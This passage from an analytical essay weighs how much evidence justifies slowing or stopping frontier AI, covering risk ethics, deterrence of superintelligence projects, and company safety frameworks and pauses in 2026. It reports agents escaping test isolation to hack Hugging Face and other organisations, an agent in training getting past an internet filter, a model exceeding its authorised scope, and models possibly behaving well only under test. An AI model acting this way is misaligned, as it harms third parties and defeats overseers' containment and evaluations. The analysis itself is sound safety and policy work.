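The premise that people are at liberty to build looks weaker if the project endangers others. Grace denies that AI researchers have any moral right to endanger the world, so on her view, making them go more carefully doesn't violate their rights. If imposing a serious risk on people without their consent is itself an interference, both the builder and anyone who would stop the project need a justification, and the presumption of liberty no longer favours the builder.

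Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Drivers might hit someone, and a bus passenger with a cold might infect a frail stranger. If every such risk violated somebody's rights, people could hardly leave the house. But if rights were violated only when harm occurred, nobody could justifiably stop a man from playing Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour before the gun fired.

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, who wanted a state that did little beyond protecting rights, asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights could be and still count as a violation. He admitted that it was hard to imagine a principled way for his own tradition to draw the line, and turned to compensation instead. A society could allow a risky activity if those who carry it out pay their victims afterwards, or if they pay everyone they expose to the risk.

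Nobody could be compensated after an extinction, so any compensation would have to be paid beforehand. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, an American with 40 years left would be owed about $100,000 for a 1 per cent risk of death. Paying that to 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion, roughly what their economy produces in a year. For a one-in-a-million risk, the payment would be $10 each, or $3.4 billion in total, which a large AI company could afford.

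Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they stop. Driving is an ordinary and important part of most people's lives, so if the law bars someone with epilepsy from driving, the people it protects should compensate him for the disadvantage. Nozick excluded Russian roulette and unusually dangerous manufacturing processes from this rule because they aren't a normal part of most people's lives. Training the most powerful AI models is much more like the manufacturing process than like driving. Nozick distrusted the state, but even by his standards, a government that forbade this training as too dangerous might owe the companies nothing.

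Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The exception doesn't depend on payment. Driving can qualify for it. Cars endanger a pedestrian, but she may drive too, she benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and traffic law limits the danger.

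Advanced AI doesn't clearly meet Hansson's criterion. It might cure a villager's disease, but she has no say in the risk and nobody has promised her the cure. Developers could improve their case by sharing the benefits and accepting rules that the people at risk helped to write. Somebody would still have to judge whether the system works to each person's advantage, and the answer may differ for the old and the young, as it did in Bostrom's calculations.

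The objection from everyday risk therefore defeats only the extreme versions of both positions. The presumption of liberty is strong when people impose small and similar risks on one another, but weak when a few people impose a large risk on everyone else. If training a model carried an undisputed 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, nobody would have the right to do it. But the risk is disputed, and a fair rule could divide the burden of proof. Critics would first have to show a credible way the project could cause a catastrophe, and the developer would then have to show that the risk is acceptable.

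### From persuasion to force

How much justification an objector needs also depends on what she intends to do. Grace notes that people who hear "slow down AI" tend to think of terrorism or industrial sabotage, though most of the options are much less extreme. People could decline to work on AI or to fund it, demonstrate its dangers, criticise companies in public, or persuade laboratories to agree on when to pause. A journal could check a discovery and record who made it without publishing the details, much as Leo Szilárd and other physicists arranged to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

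People who try to persuade others to stop a project coerce nobody, and neither does an engineer who resigns or a chipmaker who chooses not to sell. They are using their own liberty, so the presumption in favour of liberty protects them too. A government that forbids the chipmaker to sell is using coercion, though a milder form than closing the laboratory that wanted the chips.

Under a licence, developers may continue once they satisfy a regulator. Amodei proposed something close to this in late 2026, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Authorities could block training or deployment above certain levels of capability if adequate assurances of safety were missing, even without identifying an imminent danger. That requires far less evidence than showing the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act. Amodei still called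 a general pause unworkable and undesirable, so he accepts weaker evidence for delaying one model than for stopping the whole field.

Some interventions are harder to classify as persuasion or coercion. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the government had no specific legal power to block the model and no concrete threshold for doing so. This was formally a request, but Anthropic had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. An informal request can be nearly as coercive as a licensing requirement, but it gives the company no rule to satisfy and no decision to appeal.

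A legal ban leaves no lawful way to continue the project. Sabotage is worse in one respect, because the victim gets no hearing and may never learn who did it. Military force can kill people who had no part in the project, and it can start a war.

The table applies the earlier halting formula to these methods for a project with a gain of 10. The average cost of a successful stop, K/q, now includes harm to the people stopped and to bystanders. The costs are invented, and only their order matters.

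| Method | Example | Average cost of a successful stop | Halt threshold, loss of 90 | Halt threshold, loss of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Open letter | 1 | 11% | 1.1% |
| Withholding inputs | Chipmaker refuses to sell | 3 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Licensing | Regulator must approve each model | 5 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Legal ban | Prison for large training runs | 15 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Sabotage | Cyberattack on a data centre | 30 | 40% | 4% |
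| Military force | Air strike | 60 | 70% | 7% |

The threshold rises with the harm a method does, so more harmful methods should require more evidence. Each method should also be compared with the next best one. The last column instead compares an air strike with doing nothing, and so seems to permit one at an uncomfortably low risk of 7 per cent. Suppose a ban would work 80 per cent of the time and a strike 90 per cent. The strike then does 42 more units of harm per attempt and adds only ten percentage points to the chance of success, so it is better than the ban only if the risk is above 43 per cent. Anyone who proposes force should therefore have to show both that the danger is real and that milder methods would fail.

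### Weapons programmes and preventive force

Governments have had to decide how much evidence justifies attacking a suspected weapons programme. The lowest threshold on record is probably the "one per cent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind described in a 2006 book of that name. In November 2001 the CIA briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

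The public record doesn't support this doctrine well as an explanation of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though people often use it as one. President Bush's government claimed to have strong evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes, rather than a 1 per cent suspicion. Cheney's reported remark was about Pakistan and al-Qaeda. On Iraq, he told a veterans' convention in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. That October, American intelligence agencies said with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, although the State Department's analysts saw no compelling case for the nuclear one. Bush did argue for a lower standard of proof that month, when he said America could not wait for "the final proof".

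The evidence used to justify invading Iraq in 2003 was wrong. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart nuclear work. The United States had also expected Iraq to account for its old weapons and had treated gaps in the account as signs of guilt, but a country with nothing to hide can leave such gaps if its records are poor.

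A true 1 per cent threshold for war would be very hard to defend. If the estimates were accurate, 99 of every 100 wars started at that threshold would be fought over a threat that wasn't real. The monitoring group Iraq Body Count had recorded more than 100,000 civilian deaths from violence in Iraq by the end of 2011. A hundred wars on that scale would kill ten million civilians, so the one real threat would have to be worse than that to justify them. Human extinction would be worse, but a terrorist's nuclear bomb probably wouldn't. When extinction is at stake, even a sound calculation can permit force at a low probability, so an inflated estimate could easily lead to war.

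Four years later, Bush required stronger evidence before he would attack Syria. In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the United States evidence that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked Bush to bomb it. Bush writes in *Decision Points* (2010) that the CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts couldn't find the other facilities it would need. He told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign nation unless his intelligence agencies said it was a weapons programme. Cheney argued for a strike, and recalls in *In My Time* (2011) that nobody else at the meeting agreed with him.

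Analysts could have "low confidence" in a weapons programme and still think it likely. When intelligence officials briefed reporters in April 2008, they said they believed the reactor was for weapons but had little physical evidence of it. Bush therefore seems to have declined to strike because the evidence was thin, even though the probability of a weapons programme may well have been above 50 per cent. Israel, which bombed the reactor in September 2007, had the same evidence but more to fear from a Syrian bomb, so it could reasonably have a lower threshold for striking. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Islamic State later seized much of the surrounding province, so waiting for better evidence could have been dangerous.

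Force can also make the danger worse. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and more determined weapons programme.

Some people want to use the same means against superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends military enforcement of a ban if all else fails. It cites the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Three months earlier, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though it had highly enriched uranium. The strike is therefore a precedent for attacking a capability before anyone has decided to use it, which sets a low standard of evidence.

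Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that because they think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They concede in their supplement that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who also put the risk at 5 per cent could still support a treaty, but would find it much harder to justify a war.

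### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage superintelligence projects whether or not anyone signs a treaty. They call the resulting stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

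Under MAIM, rival states watch one another's AI projects. If one makes a bid for superintelligence, the others start with covert sabotage and, if necessary, escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, then wider hostilities. The prospect of this response is meant to deter every state from trying. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this less dangerous by agreeing on the order of escalation, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

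Under the proposal, a state interferes when it believes a rival's project poses an unacceptable risk, so each state sets its own threshold. The clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. The developer might lose control of the result, or the project might succeed and let one state dominate the rest. The second possibility gives rivals a reason to strike even if the technology is safe. Suppose a rival expects to lose 50 if the project succeeds and 90 if it ends in disaster. It then expects to lose at least 50 whatever the risk of disaster, so stopping the project is worthwhile if the rival loses less than 50 by doing so. Even a developer that could prove its system was safe would have to convince the rival that the system wouldn't be used against it.

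Critics doubt that states could recognise the trigger for interference, a rival's bid for superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for such a bid. They could also miss a real bid that depended on better algorithms, as many of them seem to have missed the work behind DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this difficulty among the main limits of the analogy with nuclear weapons.

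False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5 per cent of a rival's large AI projects are real bids for superintelligence, and spies identify 90 per cent of those but raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about a third of alarms would then be real. For 70 per cent of alarms to be real, the spies could raise the alarm over no more than about 2 per cent of harmless projects.

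*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to detect and disrupt it. The paper adds that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold.

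But bringing down a power grid takes a deliberate act, whereas companies are gradually handing more of their own research to AI, and no obvious step separates assistance from recursive self-improvement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a state could approach that threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. It also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

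MIRI's other main doubt is whether sabotage works. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to a saved copy of the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that deterrence would probably slow AI rather than stop it for good, and that it could lead to military escalation. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects to dominate the world may accept the delay, and its rivals would have to threaten something worse to deter it.

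Deterrence also requires each side to believe the threat. The blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme, and that states have both launched unnecessary preventive attacks and missed real dangers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project, since a state that fears sabotage must spend money on protection and may choose less provocative methods. They argue that if a state hardens its data centres and refuses all talks, its rivals can be confident that it is hostile. That inference is unsafe, because a careful developer would also harden its systems against criminals and spies.

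Researchers at the RAND Corporation called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. This reply applies the argument about imposed risk to states, and it has the same limit. Self-defence justifies force against a real bid for dominance, but two out of three alarms in the example above came from projects that threatened nobody. Their more convincing argument is that states would have reasons to attack one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a good reason to agree on inspections early, while a mistake would still do little harm.

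### Would a ban need a surveillance state?

At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. He said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

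Other opponents of a pause fear the authority that would have to enforce it worldwide. One country that refused to join could undo the pause, so the authority would need power over every state, and it might never give that power up. They regard permanent global tyranny as itself an existential catastrophe. They also expect that developers would secretly train models on computers in countries outside the agreement, and that governments inside it would consider attacking those countries.

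The main reply is that inspectors could watch large computing sites instead of people. Training the most capable models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe much more easily than a research team's progress. Zvi rejects the idea that chip controls are comparable to totalitarian surveillance, because governments already enforce similar rules in many other industries.

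Under Hendrycks's version, data centres would stay open to run existing models, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as count the buildings. Some of the tools for that don't exist yet. Even so, inspecting a few hundred industrial sites would involve far less surveillance than monitoring everyone's laptop.

A limit on training runs gets harder to enforce with time. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows 16-fold in ten years, mostly through faster chips, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 625 by then, and fewer still if algorithms improve. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites to enforce the same limit. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two but much stronger against a permanent ban.

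The risk of tyranny can go into the same calculation as the risk from AI. If someone thinks permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, and that enforcing a pause adds a 2 per cent chance of it, then the pause has to cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. They may well doubt that a six-month pause would do that. But if they put the risk from AI at 10 per cent and think a longer pause would halve it, the danger of tyranny isn't a good enough reason for them to oppose the longer pause.

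## What AI developers require before they proceed and before they stop

A developer can pause its own work without a treaty or inspectors, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each did so more than once. Both had already published a *frontier safety framework*, a set of rules that specifies which dangerous capabilities require new safeguards and which require the company to stop. Twelve AI companies had published one by the end of 2025, following a 2024 summit in Seoul.

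Under a framework, a developer first names a *capability threshold*, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. It then tests each new model for signs of that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks, or tighter security around the model's weights. If the developer can't make the safeguards good enough, it holds back the release or stops the training.

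Suppose a company counts a model as dangerous if it completes at least 6 of 10 simulated break-ins, and releases a dangerous model only if its filters block at least 99 per cent of harmful requests in tests. A model that completes 7 break-ins can go on sale if its filters block 99.5 per cent, but has to wait if they block only 95 per cent. The company has set a launch threshold without naming one, because it accepts whatever chance of disaster remains when a model only just passes. If it raises the cutoff for a dangerous model from 6 break-ins to 8, it accepts more risk without having to state a probability.

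### When nobody can rule the danger out

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools, and success in a simulation may not carry over to a real network. A framework therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. It could require safeguards only once somebody has shown that the model is dangerous. A stricter rule would require them as soon as the developer can't rule the danger out, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do without them.

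Both Anthropic and OpenAI have used the stricter rule. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against biological weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them, although it had not confirmed the need. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology on similar grounds. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI launched as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

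OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, the next level up, it also requires them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. If it had waited for that confirmation before pausing the work, the work could have continued under the weaker controls for another 25 days.

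Acting on a mere possibility makes sense when the action sacrifices little. Suppose a project has a potential gain of 10 and a potential loss of 90, and safeguards costing 1 would prevent nine tenths of the loss, or 81. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. Abandoning the project means giving up the whole gain, so it makes sense only above 10 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, the developer should add the safeguards and carry on. The "cannot rule out" rule sets a low threshold for taking precautions, so a developer can follow it faithfully without ever coming close to stopping.

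Taken literally, the rule requires no minimum evidence of danger, since nobody can rule anything out completely. The developer has to judge which doubts are serious enough to count, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement. The rule also has more effect as models improve. Once a model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can no longer show that the model is below a capability threshold, so the developer has to find harder tests or treat the model as dangerous.

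### What the companies have promised

The frameworks are weakest on the last step, stopping. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares all twelve with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

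One criterion was whether the company commits to halting if it can't put the required safeguards in place. The highest score was 50 per cent, and eight of the twelve companies scored 25 per cent or less. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as a pause, and many leave it unclear who would make them. A company can keep a promise to consider a pause without ever pausing. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often relying on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure either.

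Vague wording may even be legally safer. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a precise commitment to stop carries more legal risk than a loose one. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

The scores measure what companies have written, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework requires. They also depend on the assessors' judgement, and they predate Anthropic's decision in early 2026 to rewrite the clause in question.

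The three best-known frameworks differ on when the developer would stop, and on whether a competitor's behaviour can release it from that obligation. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules after the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

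Google DeepMind's commitment was looser than OpenAI's, under which OpenAI would have to justify any exception case by case. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model posed risks that available safeguards couldn't handle, its response "may" include putting development or deployment on hold. It added that whether it adopted the framework at all might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar.

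Anthropic used to have the clearest promise to pause. Its original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, and that Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. The burden of proof was on the company, so it had to stop if the evidence was inconclusive.

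Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, which is mainly to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that concern competitors.

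*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day by someone who had pushed for the rewrite, defends it and argues that people had misread the old policy as binding. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This describes the old text fairly, but it also means the pledge was weakest when stopping would put Anthropic behind, which was the situation it was meant for.

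Under this clause, Anthropic has to stop only if the danger is serious and it has a significant lead. The condition about a lead has some logic, because stopping prevents less harm if a rival is about to build the same thing. But Dario Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, the condition will seldom be met, and when it isn't met, no evidence of danger, however strong, would oblige Anthropic to stop under this clause.

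### The stops of 2026

The table lists the main stops of 2026 and what came before each. *Reinforcement learning*, which appears twice, trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| Stop | What came before it | Kind of evidence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning of its latest models | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Harm | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
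| August: Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses riskier reinforcement learning | Its models broke into three organisations | Harm | Several weeks |
| September: OpenAI pauses training and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training got around internet restrictions | Failed safeguard | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in internal tests | Failed test | October release called off |
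| November: Anthropic delays training its next model | No incident | Missing assurance | At least six weeks |

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Less than a week after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just rated Critical, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

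Anthropic's stop in August also followed harm. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that Claude models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The tests had been set up wrongly, which gave the models access to systems they should never have reached. Anthropic stopped the external tests and paused the riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

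On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and put questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the pause to an internal model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet. On any of these accounts, OpenAI stopped a great deal of work because a barrier it relied on had failed, even though the failure had done little damage.

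The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to the sequence that a framework describes. Reuters reported that OpenAI tested the model before release and found that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, and that the company's own researchers had voiced concerns. That test was about the model's behaviour, though, whereas frameworks mostly focus on what a model can do. The stops that followed break-ins fit the sequence less well, because the danger came to light by accident, and a framework can't help much when a model crosses a threshold during the test meant to detect it.

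Stopping after harm works if the harm is small and comes early. Hugging Face recovered from the attack, and OpenAI learned something useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) treated the attack as a sample of what a stronger system might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every leading developer to act as if the incident had been its own. That standard requires less evidence than waiting for one's own models to cause harm, and it makes better use of an accident that everyone can study.

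On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay. The passage appears in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

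Anthropic is using the delay to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computers that better protect the model's weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. For this one model, the burden of proof is on the developer, and the training run doesn't start if the evidence is inconclusive.

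Weak evidence can easily justify a short delay. Suppose, with the usual gain of 10 and loss of 90, that a six-week delay reduces the gain by 0.1 and that the extra work would prevent a tenth of the possible loss, or 9. The delay is then worthwhile, by the earlier formula for waiting, if the risk is above 0.1/(0.1 + 9), or about 1.1 per cent.

The testing organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks now brings as much progress as twelve did then. A developer would therefore give up more progress by waiting six weeks, but more untested capability would arrive in that time if it didn't wait.

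### Who decides that the evidence is good enough

OpenAI will resume when it is "confident", and Anthropic when it is "satisfied". An outsider cannot tell from either word whether the condition has been met.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market flotation. The article concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would have disrupted little and would show little about what Anthropic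 is willing to give up.

The size of the sacrifice is also hard to judge from the share price. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which required some funds to buy the stock.

Evaluators who work inside the company could answer some of these doubts. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and he says they have begun work. They could confirm when a training run was due and when it started. They could also say whether the new security is good enough, but only if Anthropic has written down in advance what "good enough" means. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that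 date. Pretraining may begin in the same month.

Anthropic has also introduced a delay that requires no evidence. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. A fixed wait avoids arguments about whether a danger is real, and evaluators can check the dates. But Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work, and the wait will help only if someone uses it to look for problems and has the authority to extend it.

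### Evidence before training

In September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should make a safety case before starting a frontier training run. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers that write safety cases usually write them for the release of a finished model, which can be too late. A check before release would not have prevented two of OpenAI's own incidents, because the agent that got past the internet filter was still in training and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested.

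Under most frameworks, a training run goes ahead unless a test reveals a dangerous capability. This proposal would shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to make a safety case before the run begins, so missing evidence would count against training.

A safety case for training is difficult to make because the system doesn't exist yet. Safety cases for AI generally make one or more of three arguments: that the model is incapable of serious harm, that outside controls would prevent harm if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. Before training, the first argument is a forecast, which gets weaker as the training run gets more ambitious. The third depends on how training turns out. Controls are the easiest to examine in advance, because the developer can have existing models try to break them. A safety case for training would therefore probably rely heavily on containment,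 which failed in July and September.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument for models that already exist. Anthropic claims that severe, hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, based on four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, its review of how it trained these models, and its tests of the models themselves. Each supports only a weaker conclusion, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. However, several could fail at once if models have become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly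 as models get larger.

Before training, Anthropic could not test the new model and could review only its training plan. It would have to draw on experience with smaller models, and that experience is least reliable if behaviour changes suddenly with scale.

A safety case can be wrong, and as with the collider, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the stated risk. If a developer puts the chance of disaster from a training run at one in 1,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance that its analysis is mistaken and the true figure is 10 per cent, the overall risk is about 0.6 per cent. The run would pass a threshold of 1 per cent but fail one of 0.1 per cent. Requiring a safety case makes the developer responsible for producing the evidence, but how much protection this gives depends on the standard of proof and on who reviews the case. If developers approve their own safety cases, an over-optimistic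 one will approve a run that it should have stopped.

### "If we ever came to believe differently"

So far, Anthropic has stopped only single activities, each for a limited time. Amodei's essay of 30 November gives one condition, in parentheses, for stopping altogether. He again rejects a general pause, writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

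This promise is stronger than the company's policy in one respect, because Amodei doesn't make it conditional on a lead over competitors. It would apparently hold even if China carried on. But it is a remark in an essay, with no procedure attached.

Amodei's sentence puts the burden of proof on the doubters. Anthropic continues unless it becomes convinced that AI can't be built safely, so it continues if the evidence is inconclusive. Taken literally, the standard for stopping is also very high, because it is much harder to show that something is impossible than that it is likely to go wrong. When one safety method fails, another may still work. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 70 per cent chance that a safe method exists, and a 90 per cent chance of finding it in time if one exists. It could sincerely say that building AI safely is possible, while facing a 37 per cent chance of failure.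 The sentence doesn't specify any finding that would change Amodei's mind, such as several generations of models in a row becoming harder to control.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, reads the position as a refusal to stop alone unless Anthropic thinks doom is inevitable, and defends it. He argues that leaving the race is a bad bet if the company sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome when it builds AI quickly itself and a 60 per cent chance when others do. This is Tan's "saviour premium" again, and it will most persuade the most overconfident developer. On this reading, Anthropic does have a threshold for stopping that falls short of certain doom, but the threshold depends on how dangerous it believes the other companies are, so evidence about its own models alone could never settle whether to stop.

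Amodei would probably object to the whole calculation. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that careful developers can make the risk very small. That is a good reason not to treat 25 per cent as a constant, but a developer still needs a threshold for deciding whether the risk that remains after taking care is low enough. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that good practice will be enough without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". A company that required a safety case for its strategy, as OpenAI proposes for a training run, would have to show why good practice will be enough.

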